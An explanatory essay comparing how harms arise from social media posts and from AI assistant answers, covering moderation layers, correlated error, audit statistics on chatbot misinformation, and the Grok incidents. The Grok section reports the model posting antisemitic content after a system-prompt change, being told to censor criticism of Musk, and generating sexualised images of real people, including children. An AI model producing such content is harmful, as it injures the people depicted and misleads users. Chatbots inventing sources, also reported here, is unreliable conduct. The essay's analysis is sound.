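# How the harms of generative AI differ from those of social media: private conversation versus mass distribution

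## What platforms and assistants do, and how each is moderated

Social media platforms, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, store users' posts and show them to other users. An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, answers one user in a conversation. It uses a generative AI model, a program that generates new text or images using patterns it learned from a very large body of existing material. Companion chatbots, which people talk to more for company than for information, are also AI assistants.

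Both kinds of service reach a large share of the world's population. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, averaged 3.64 billion daily users across its apps in the third quarter of 2026, including the messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company's own products. Daily and weekly counts can't be compared precisely, but assistants are clearly no longer a niche product.

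Content moderation is the general name for how every such company decides what people may say or see on its service and enforces those decisions. Gahntz (2023), in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, defined it in the usual, narrower sense as how platforms decide what stays up and what comes down. That definition fits assistants poorly because their answers are not normally posted publicly. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, used a broader definition that includes the design of whatever a model generates. Moderation is part of platform governance, which in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) also covers how platforms educate users and how creators earn money from their content.

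### One post on a platform

Suppose someone writes a post recommending a three-day fast as a cure for migraine. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, describes four layers such a post can pass through. They are the inventory, which is everything the platform stores; the ranking, which determines what users see first; the recommendations, which the platform actively puts in front of people; and advertising. The company can intervene at any layer, and it applies a different standard at each.

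At the inventory layer, the company decides whether to host the post. Meta's *Policies* apply one set of Community Standards to users everywhere and to all types of content, including AI-generated content. They separate what Meta forbids outright from what it allows under conditions or can judge only with more context.

According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), almost all major platforms use machine learning classifiers as the first line of moderation. These programs sort text or images into categories such as allowed and not allowed. People mostly review edge cases and appeals, and they increasingly label the examples from which the classifiers learn. According to TikTok's *Content violations and bans*, the platform may check a post when a user uploads it, again when it gains popularity and again when someone reports it. If TikTok finds a violation,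 it removes the post (a takedown), tells the author why and offers an appeal.

Platforms may also downrank a post that passes these checks, which means they leave it up but show it to fewer people. YouTube describes its approach as remove, reduce, raise and reward. It takes down videos that break its rules, limits the spread of those that come close, promotes authoritative sources when people look for news, and rewards creators it trusts.

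Platforms apply even stricter rules to the content they recommend. Facebook keeps some content out of its recommendations that it still allows elsewhere because, according to its *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020), recommended posts come from accounts the user never chose to follow. TikTok, in a filing to the state of California, likewise distinguished its rules for what it allows from its standards for the For You feed, where it recommends videos. YouTube also holds creators who want a share of advertising revenue to what it calls "a higher bar".

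The fasting post could therefore stay on its author's page, where followers can find it, but never reach a stranger's feed or earn advertising revenue. Forum AI explains this by the principle that companies intervene more aggressively when they, rather than users, choose what is shown, and when the potential audience is larger.

### One question to an assistant

Suppose a person with migraine asks an assistant whether a three-day fast would cure it. The company has already done much to determine the answer by training the model. The law professor Gilad Abiri describes the stages of training in *Generative AI as Digital Media*. The developer first collects a very large dataset. In pre-training, the model learns the general patterns of that material without specific guidance. In fine-tuning, people supply labelled examples that pair particular inputs with the outputs they want.

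Forum AI adds that a company can also train for safety by filtering the dataset before pre-training and by later using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some responses and penalises others. As a result, a model may tend to answer questions about fasting cautiously even if nobody at the company wrote a rule about fasting.

When the question arrives, a classifier or a simpler filter may check it before the model does anything. Early filters could be crude. Gahntz described how Midjourney, an image generator, tried to prevent sexualised pictures by banning a list of terms about the reproductive system, so a user who typed "cervix" got no image. A filter like that blocks medical students along with people looking for pornography. Forum AI would prefer that companies use this stage to gather context rather than turn questions away. For the fasting question, that might include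 whether the person is pregnant or takes insulin.

The model then writes its answer. It may search the web first. Abiri notes that searching does not retrain the model and only gives it newer text to use in the response. The user may get a full answer, a hedged one, or a refusal of all or part of the request. Another classifier may check the response. According to Forum AI, most teams let the user see the response while this check is still running, because they expect most responses to be fine.

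Companies can also restrict whole accounts and models. Gahntz pointed to OpenAI's usage policy, under which the company may suspend people who use its models for fraud or malware, and to Snapchat, which added its own precautions to its My AI chatbot. Sites that host models can also block access to them. In 2022 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, blocked downloads of GPT-4Chan, a language model trained on material from a far-right message board.

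The two paths differ most in how many separate decisions they contain. A platform can keep a post but rank it low, or rank it normally but withhold it from recommendations. In an assistant, as Forum AI describes it, a single model handles inventory, ranking and recommendation, including the closing offer to help with something else. The company therefore cannot leave the fasting advice in place and show it to fewer people. It also lacks most of the evidence that platforms get from how quickly and in what pattern people reshare posts.

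### Appel's comparison, and what has changed since

Appel's paper was an early systematic attempt to compare assistants and social media platforms. It starts from a list of features that Herbert Clark drew up in 1996 to describe face-to-face conversation. Appel, a communication researcher then at Stanford, dropped some of these, added others and applied the resulting list to commonly used products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Facebook and X. Assistants and platforms share 12 of the 21 features on the final list. For example, both use AI, record what users do and make it difficult to find out how the system reached a decision.

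They differ on the other nine. Six of these matter most for how harm arises and what a company can do about it. Appel also discusses a seventh difference, the source of income, but does not include it in the list.

| Feature | Platforms, according to Appel | Assistants, according to Appel | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | Other people, with the platform in between | The assistant itself | Broadly the same |
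| Links between users | Yes | No | ChatGPT has shared spaces and shared tasks |
| Items served | Many | Usually a single answer | Broadly the same in ordinary chat |
| Endless supply | Yes, through infinite scroll and auto-play | No, output follows a request | Always-on agents work on continuing tasks |
| Timing of moderation | Mostly after posting | Before the user receives the answer | Both services can act before and after display |
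| Visibility of moderation | Mostly visible | Mostly invisible | Depends on the measure and on who is looking |
| Main income | Advertising | Subscriptions, often with a free tier | OpenAI has tested advertising in ChatGPT |

The entries on links between users and on endless supply have become outdated fastest. In September 2026, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a surface that people and AI agents share, and introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the launch, lists the products: Dots, personal agents that stay on all the time; ChatGPT Space, where people and Dots work together; and tasks that a team can share. Meta also has an agent, called Muse. Veiga reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for it by October 2026.

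These products weaken Appel's contrast without removing it. Unlike a public feed, which connects strangers, a shared workspace connects people who already work together, although some products fall between the two. An always-on agent can produce output without a fresh request, but it is still working on a task its user gave it. Memory does little to weaken the contrast, because Appel had already counted personalisation as a feature that social media and generative AI share, and gave a chatbot's memory as an example.

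Advertising may matter more in the long run. By early 2026, OpenAI had begun testing clearly labelled advertisements below answers in ChatGPT's free and Go tiers in the United States, according to The Keyword's *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users*. Abiri blames digital media's economic model for putting engagement and revenue ahead of public welfare. Advertising gives a company more reason to prolong each visit than subscriptions do, so a shift towards advertising would bring assistants closer to the incentives that critics have long attributed to platforms. A labelled test in one country is only weak evidence that this has happened.

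The contrast in timing is less sharp than the table suggests. Appel wrote that platforms tend to moderate only after a post has appeared, but they also check posts at the time of writing, before anyone else sees them. Forum AI describes this as the natural first instinct of a new safety team. An assistant, meanwhile, may moderate words the user has already seen if it displays its answer while a classifier is still checking it.

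The point about visibility needs a similar qualification. TikTok gives users a reason when it removes their post, but users whose post only becomes ineligible for the For You feed have to turn on analytics in the app's settings to see that decision. Readers who would otherwise have come across the post may never learn of either decision. An assistant's user can see an outright refusal, but can't easily see how training affected an answer that looks complete. Appel's point holds up well here, since the model usually responds with something and may give no reason for what it leaves out.

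### Whether the differences are of degree or of kind

Appel concludes that, for regulation, social media and generative AI differ mostly in degree. Companies of both kinds must moderate content, use moderation systems that outsiders struggle to inspect, and have been accused of political bias. AI companies can therefore learn from platforms' experience, for example by opening their systems to researchers, setting up independent oversight boards, and hiring staff to work on elections and young people's wellbeing.

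Abiri reaches a similar view through media history, calling generative AI an evolution rather than a revolution. Search engines, social media and assistants all depend on algorithms and large amounts of data. A few large corporations control most of them, and together they have taken over much of the gatekeeping that newspapers and broadcasters used to do. Abiri argues that treating assistants as wholly new risks repeating the mistake that left search engines and social media unregulated for decades.

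Others put more weight on the fact that an assistant writes what it shows. Forum AI argues that platforms spent fifteen years deciding whether a given post should stay up, but that an assistant's words do not exist until someone asks for them, so the company must instead decide what a good answer would be. This somewhat overstates how binary platform moderation was, since the essay itself describes companies using ranking and recommendation to reduce a post's reach without removing it. Forum AI also has an interest in the conclusion, because its business is evaluating AI answers. The underlying observation is still sound, because a platform can host people who disagree about whether fasting cures migraine without taking a view itself, while an assistant asked the same question has to write something, even if only a refusal.

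The two positions conflict less than they first appear to. Appel and Abiri write mainly about companies and the institutions that might hold them to account, and an oversight board or a research access programme does not depend on a stored post. Forum AI writes about the daily work of moderation, which changes a great deal when there is no stored post.

Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, accept parts of both. They are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, and they believe many of its lessons carry over to assistants. They also acknowledge that platforms deal mainly with what users may post, while disputes over assistants concern information the company's own product supplies. In December 2025 they called the written rules for assistants "paper-thin", noting that Meta's use policy for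 its assistant ran to just over three pages, against roughly 80 pages of standards for its platforms. These page counts probably exaggerate the gap, because AI companies also set out rules in the specifications and constitutions that describe how their models should behave.

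## Private conversation and mass distribution defined

In a private conversation with an assistant, normally only the user sees the answer, though the company can also look at it. Mass distribution means showing the same item to many people, through followers, sharing or recommendation. Each combines five properties that can vary separately, so the two are not simple opposites.

Audience is the number of people who see one item, such as a post, a message or an answer. It differs from the size of the service. ChatGPT has a huge number of users, but an ordinary answer has an audience of one. Audience also differs from visibility, which is whether people outside the exchange can see the item if they look. A public post that nobody has read has no audience, but any journalist or researcher could find it.

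The composer is whoever chose the words or made the picture. On a platform this is usually another user, while with an assistant it is the company's model. Users also help compose the text when they ask an assistant for an essay defending a conclusion they have already picked.

Request concerns whether the recipient asked for the item. Someone who types a question has asked for an answer, while someone who opens a feed has not asked for any particular post. Following an account falls in between.

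Sameness is whether different recipients get the same content. It has two levels, wording and claim, because two items can make the same claim in entirely different words. Software can easily match identical wording, but recognising the same slant in a thousand different wordings is much harder.

### A million private letters

Suppose an author wants to convince a million people that fasting cures migraine. She writes each of them a separate letter, discusses their particular circumstances and never reuses a sentence. Only the recipient sees each letter. No letter has been mass-distributed, yet one author has pushed a million people toward the same belief.

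If each letter tells the true story of a different patient who felt better after fasting, a fact-checker who obtained one letter might find nothing wrong with it. The distortion comes from the author's choice of stories, and only someone who compares many letters can detect it.

Now suppose that a million independent authors write one letter each, and that in both cases any given letter has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. The expected number of bad letters is 10,000 either way. With independent authors, the actual number will almost always be within a few hundred of that, and the mistakes will differ, with some authors overselling fasting and others wrongly dismissing it. If the single author repeats any mistake in every letter, there is a 99% chance that no letter contains a serious error and a 1% chance that all million do.

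Most real cases lie between these extremes. If N is the number of letters, p the chance that any one contains the error, and ρ the correlation between errors in any two letters, then the variance of the number of bad letters is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For a million letters and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 100 when ρ is zero and about 10,000 when ρ is 0.01. At this scale, even a weak correlation adds far more to the variance than independent errors do.

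Correlated error is the same mistake or slant appearing in many separate conversations because one AI model produced them all. The cause may be the model's training or its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before a conversation begins. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users asked about fasting and migraine in a given week, and the model gave the same bad advice 5% of the time, 60,000 people would receive it without any single answer going viral. These rates are invented, and measured error rates vary widely by subject.

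The comparison with the letter writer has limits. People have to raise a subject before an assistant can mislead them about it. Answers also vary with the phrasing of the question, the user's history, any web search and some built-in randomness, so ρ is below one. A company can correct future answers for everyone at once, which would be hard to do with a million independent authors, but the correction does not reach people who have already acted on the old answer. Two friends who consult the same assistant may also mistake its matching answers for independent opinions.

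A social media platform can also slant what many users see in the same direction, since one recommendation system ranks posts for all of them. But outsiders can at least examine the public posts.

### Cases that fit neither side

Several common products and situations combine the five properties in other ways.

| Case | Audience of one item | Composer | Visible to outsiders | Requested by the recipient | Same for different recipients |
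|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted group chat | A few people to hundreds or more | Members, who may forward other people's material | No, unless a member leaks it | They joined the group but did not request the item | Yes, and forwarding can carry it to other groups |
| AI summary above search results | Often one | The search company's model, drawing on other people's pages | Not that copy, but anyone can try the same search | They asked the question, but perhaps not for a summary | Often similar in substance |
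| Grok's reply in a public thread on X | One to millions | The model, after a user's prompt | Yes | The prompter asked, other readers did not | Yes for one reply; separate replies may share a slant |
| Shared or accidentally published chat | One at first, then possibly many | The user and the model | Yes, once it is public | The first user asked, later readers did not | Yes |
| Feed of AI-made video | Up to millions | A model, usually after a user's prompt | Usually | No | Yes for each video |
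| Persona bot, an account with an invented personality | One for a message, many for a post | A model, under its operator's instructions | Posts yes, messages no | Often no | Wording varies, slant may not |
| Agent that posts for its user | The same as for any other post | A model, pursuing the user's goal | Yes, if the post is public | The user did, readers did not | Yes for one post; separate agents may write alike |

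A rumour can pass from one group chat to another and reach as many people as a viral post without any outside researcher seeing it. The feed of AI-made video differs from an ordinary video platform only in that AI composes the videos, so most of what companies know about moderating video should apply. The persona bot is most like the letter writer, because it can approach many people unasked, vary its words and keep to one aim.

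A private chat becomes mass distribution when it is published, even if its wording stays the same. Something similar happened in May 2024, when Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, recommended eating rocks and the response spread on social media. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, suggest that people who shared such answers were drawing attention to the technology's flaws. The same answer therefore reached the searcher as apparent advice and the later audience as an example of bad advice. For this reason, it makes more sense to apply the five properties to each exposure, meaning one person seeing one item, than to a whole product.

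Some platforms also combine generative AI with mass distribution. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* examines 40 platforms, ten of which use generative AI for tasks such as summarising users' posts or producing content of their own. Quora, a question-and-answer site, publishes AI answers to selected questions.

### Grok's public replies and images

Grok is the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X can tag its account in a public thread, and everyone who reads the thread can see its reply. People can also talk to Grok in private through a standalone service.

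In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory, in conversations. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company attributed this to an unauthorised change. It gave the same explanation when Grok later expressed scepticism that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. In February that year, an xAI engineer had instructed Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. X users were the first to notice both problems.

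A worse failure followed in July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler (Burke, 2025, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*). Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a weekend change in the system prompt, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, Musk first blamed the bot for being "too compliant to user prompts". The company later traced the behaviour to an update on 7 July that restored outdated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours.

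These explanations are compatible, because users' prompts influenced which subjects came up while the shared instructions skewed replies across many threads. This is an example of correlated error, although the 16 hours measure how long the fault lasted, not how many replies it altered. More people saw the replies because they were public, but strangers could also compare them. In private chats, each user would have seen one strange answer, with no easy way to learn that others were getting the same.

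The episode with the most victims began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Its count covered nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days.

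According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center analysed a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million that Grok had generated. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children therefore rests on about 100 images in the sample, which implies a sampling error of roughly 20% either way, before any mistakes in classification. Even the low end of that range is alarming. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, which is firmer than an extrapolation allows.

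X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026, but Engadget noted reports that the standalone app still undressed people in images. Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia temporarily banned Grok, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a *Wired* investigation had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people) still accessible on Grok's website.

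Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act covers images that users can share with one another, but generally not images that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one exchange without searching the internet. The exception is pornographic output, which requires age checks. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of illegal images on X, but not the creation of identical images by the standalone Grok service.

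By October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then, X had changed its systems to consistently block pornography for under-18s and users who had not verified their age.

In 2026, the European Commission announced a separate inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The inquiry was still open in December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect.

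### AI-made content that people post

Grok's images combine two kinds of harm that usually occur separately. An assistant can harm the person who asked, for example by persuading someone with diabetes to fast. AI-made content on a platform harms other people who see it or appear in it. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the harm would remain if the user never shared the output. The bad medical advice would still be dangerous, but a fake photograph of an explosion would fool nobody. Intimate deepfakes are harder to classify, and since February 2026 UK law has prohibited creating or requesting them as well as sharing them.

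In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute, and that distribution is the harder part. Their example was a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. The image was crude, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The fake spread because the account that posted it had a blue check on Twitter (now X) and other verified accounts with large followings repeated it.

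Kapoor and Narayanan made an exception for intimate deepfakes and for scams that clone a relative's or manager's voice, because these do serious damage without a large audience. Grok's image feature weakens their argument in a different way. It posted images directly into threads people were already reading, so creating and distributing an image became a single step.

Fisher and colleagues argue that platforms need no special rules about AI for content that users post. If one person types a false claim about eating rocks and another copies the same sentence from a chatbot, the two posts are equally likely to mislead readers who don't know where either sentence came from. Separate rules also tend to leave gaps. For example, Meta's former policy on manipulated media applied only to videos that showed people saying words they had not said. To close every such gap, a platform would have to write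 a second version of its whole rulebook for AI. Existing rules on misinformation, intimate images and hate speech can already cover AI-generated posts.

Labels complicate this argument but do not defeat it. A label may make a fake recording of a politician recognisable as satire, so that the same rule against misleading people would no longer prohibit it. A label does much less to protect someone whose face appears in a pornographic image. Fisher and colleagues also accept that platforms can restrict harmful posts by bots more readily than those by people, because bots have no free speech rights.

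The volume of AI-generated content is a more serious difficulty. Fisher and colleagues agree that generative AI massively increases the problem, and they consider whether platforms should ban AI-made content altogether because it might become a "firehose" of harmful material. They think a ban is premature, and unworkable while platforms cannot reliably detect such content. A reviewer of their paper suggested that large amounts of synthetic content could distort people's view of reality even if each item were harmless. They reply that authentic content can do the same. For example, someone who sees university students only in videos of angry protests will get a false impression of them. A platform's duty to choose responsibly what it shows should therefore apply to all content, whether or not it was made with AI.

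This reply works for the wording of rules, since using a model to produce more posts does not make any one of them worse, but it works less well for enforcement. Moderators who judge posts one at a time will miss a slant that exists only across many posts, as with the letters. They may also fall behind when one person can produce thousands of variations in an afternoon. Volume is a good reason to limit how often accounts can post, change what the platform recommends and expand review, but a weak reason to define harmful content differently for AI.

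Platforms' written policies mostly follow the approach that Fisher and colleagues recommend. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined policies and announcements collected from 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Of these platforms, 27 explicitly described how they govern AI-made content, and 25 of those 27 extended existing rules to it. Eighteen had provisions for disclosing or labelling it, and six limited how people could earn money from it. The study covers what platforms stated publicly, which may differ from what they enforced.

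Only five platforms restricted posting or sharing AI-generated material that broke no other rule, and they did so more out of concern for quality and ownership than danger. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, bans AI-generated answers partly because anyone who wanted one could have asked an assistant directly. Yelp bans AI-written reviews. Medium, a publishing site, allows fully AI-generated articles but doesn't distribute them widely. Yelp and Medium rely more on downranking than on finding and removing every violation, which the researchers attribute to unreliable detection, especially of text. Labels can also be mistaken, and only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal one.

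Seventeen of the platforms also offered their own AI tools, and 14 described controls on what those tools produce or how people may share it. LinkedIn and TikTok check the output again when a user decides to post it, just before something made for one person becomes available to many. A platform loses the chance for this second check when its assistant replies directly in public.

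## False claims: shared posts and answers on request

A false claim, for example that a three-day fast cures migraine, can reach people through a shared post or an assistant's answer. The number of people the post misleads depends mainly on how far it spreads, while the number the assistant misleads depends on how many people ask and how often its answer is wrong.

### The arithmetic of exposure

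Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people initially see the fasting post, and each view leads on average to 0.9 further views through sharing or recommendation. The first 1,000 views lead to 900 more, those lead to 810, and so on. The total is 1,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 1,000/(1 − 0.9), or 10,000 views. If each view leads to only 0.8 further views, the total is 1,000/(1 − 0.8), or 5,000. A platform can therefore halve the post's total views by making it slightly less likely to spread. If each view led to one or more further views, the post would keep spreading until it ran short of new viewers.

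Faster takedowns also prevent more views. If each round of sharing reaches 0.9 times as many viewers as the one before, a post that starts with 1,000 viewers has had about 4,100 views after five rounds, counting those first viewers as round one. Removing the post then prevents about 5,900 further views, while removing it after ten rounds prevents only about 3,500.

An assistant's wrong answers can mislead many people without being shared, as the earlier calculation about fasting advice showed. At the same 5% error rate, answers to a million questions could mislead up to 50,000 people, depending on how many ask twice or don't believe the answer. If the company halved the error rate after the first 200,000 questions, the remaining 800,000 would produce 20,000 wrong answers instead of 40,000. But a platform that removes a false post may still have to find copies of it.

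### What people see on platforms

Social media contains far less misinformation than many people believe, according to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review of behavioural research by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) in *Nature*. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. In one study covered by the review, untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. In another, they made up between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic across the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021.

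Even these averages overstate what a typical user sees, because a small minority accounts for most of the exposure. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users received 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. Budak and colleagues conclude that these users mostly seek such content out, and that recommendation algorithms on average push people towards more moderate material. One of the review's authors told Undark, in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), that books, films and radio met the same demand before social media.

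Large totals can therefore mislead. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but they made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Counts of shares also mislead, because what people share in public differs from what they read in private. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to "fake news" sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

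Budak and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these measurements. Most of the studies rate whole websites instead of individual articles. This overstates exposure by counting everything on an unreliable site as false, and it misses false articles on sites that fact-checkers trust or have never looked at. Few of the studies can measure what people view inside mobile apps, and most of the evidence comes from the United States and western Europe.

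Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) called the fight against misinformation urgent in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, published in the same issue of *Nature*. A longer reply, *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2025), rejected two arguments for playing the problem down: that misinformation is rare, and that it has no causal influence on politics or behaviour. It objected most strongly to the inference that policymakers can safely ignore misinformation. Budak and colleagues do not draw that inference. They want to hold platforms accountable for the small groups who see the most false and extreme content (1% of 100 million users is still a million people), because they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest there.

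A study of vaccine content on Facebook, published by Jennifer Allen and colleagues in *Science* in 2024, complicates both positions. It found that misleading posts about vaccination that fact-checkers had not flagged affected people's intentions to get vaccinated much more than outright falsehoods did, because the unflagged posts reached more people. People may therefore see few provably false claims but many misleading ones, much as the letter writer could mislead a million people using only true stories.

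### Claims in ordinary conversations

Social media platforms remain a more common source of news than AI assistants, but the gap is narrowing. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026), summarising the Reuters Institute's annual survey, reports that 10% of respondents worldwide and 16% of those under 35 now use AI chatbots for news. The worldwide figure rose three percentage points in a year. In Britain, one in five adults use AI for news, according to Ofcom figures reported in Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

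People also pick up factual claims from assistants when they are not looking for news or even for information. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT, excluding those about mathematics and programming. The researchers used a language model to extract factual claims from ChatGPT's answers by two methods, one of which found almost three times as many claims as the other. Two of them then judged whether each of 100 claims from each method needed checking against an outside source ("Cows drink water" does not), and a third settled disagreements.

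With the first method, 45.1% of conversations contained at least one factual claim, and 40% of the claims that the researchers assessed needed checking. Multiplying these gives an estimate that 18% of conversations contained a claim that needed checking. The same calculation for the second method gives 51% (79.0% × 64%). Both estimates are conservative because they assume at most one claim per conversation, when most contained many. The estimate from the automatic classifier that agreed best with the human judgements was 76%.

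Only about a third of the users' messages asked for information. Others asked for stories, edits or plans, but the answers still contained claims about the world. One user asked for a pretend lawsuit over a punch in an Ontario park, and ChatGPT wrote one that relied on a nonexistent "Torture Act". People who ask for a piece of writing may not think to check its facts.

*WILDCLAIMS* measures how often people receive claims that need checking, not how often those claims are wrong, so it doesn't show that up to half of conversations contain misinformation. It suggests that false answers may be spread more evenly across users than dubious links are, because a person who never visits a conspiracy site may still ask a chatbot for help with a legal letter.

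### Audits of accuracy

Researchers usually measure errors by asking assistants their own questions and checking the answers. The largest such audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news and current affairs.

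The main audits of 2026 are narrower and test whether assistants repeat particular falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, took part in all three audits in the table below. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) uses claims on controversial topics in the news. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote questions about falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) compares Chinese and Western chatbots on pro-China claims.

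| Audit | Questions | Systems | What counts against the assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, October 2025 | News and current affairs, in 14 languages | 4 assistants | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% of answers |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 provably false claims spreading online | 11 chatbots | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 state-backed falsehoods, each in a neutral and a leading version | 6 chatbots | Anything short of a clear debunking | About a quarter |
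| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | Pro-China false claims | 10 Western and 7 Chinese chatbots | Failing to debunk, including by declining to answer | 24% Western, 53% Chinese |

The EBU's 45% in the table covers much more than false statements. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. Lin and Blachez attribute most of the gap between Chinese and Western chatbots to refusals on topics Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user without a correction but doesn't give them false information.

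NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But the chatbots also answered more questions. The share they declined fell from 31% to zero over the same period, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If every remaining answer was a debunking, debunkings rose too, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, which is much less than a doubling.

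How products rank also depends on the test. Gemini had one of the lowest rates of repeating false claims in the August 2025 audit, at about 17%, according to The Decoder. But it did worst in the EBU's study of news answers, published two months later, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

There are signs of improvement. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the BBC's part of the EBU study. The EBU and NewsGuard both have an interest in the results, since broadcasters compete with assistants for the public's attention and NewsGuard's business is judging reliability. But both publish their criteria, and the NPR audit, whose criteria are especially detailed, reached a fairly favourable conclusion.

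Unlike most audits, NPR's also compared assistants with what people would otherwise have used. It put the same 30 questions to search engines and measured how often each tool failed to challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search links, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often, though Google's did much better than Bing's. The test was lenient for both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot's answer avoided the worst category if it included a correction anywhere.

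That leniency can hide poor answers. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The chatbot mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that no official source had confirmed the figure. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a related problem, in which chatbots get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy.

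### Why audit rates are not rates in ordinary use

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that NewsGuard draws its questions from a catalogue of provably false claims. Half of NPR's questions assumed that the falsehood was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. Questions like these are adversarial, meaning the researchers chose them because an assistant might get them wrong. Google objected that such queries are "rare" and do not represent normal use.

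Suppose, for example, that one question in 10,000 concerns a falsehood of this kind, and that an assistant fails on 25% of those questions and gives a seriously wrong answer to 2% of all others. Out of a million questions, the first group produces 25 failures and the second almost 20,000. An audit of only the first group would find a failure rate of 25%, although the overall rate is about 2%. An adversarial audit can therefore exaggerate how often an assistant is wrong without showing where most of its mistakes occur.

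Despite Google's objection, these audits are useful for estimating what happens when someone hears a rumour and asks an assistant about it, as many people may do at once during a war or an election. But their results should be compared with those of other adversarial tests. NPR's failure rate of about 25% is a share of difficult questions, while the 5.9% figure for untrustworthy sites is a share of the news visits people actually made, so the two figures don't show that assistants are four times worse.

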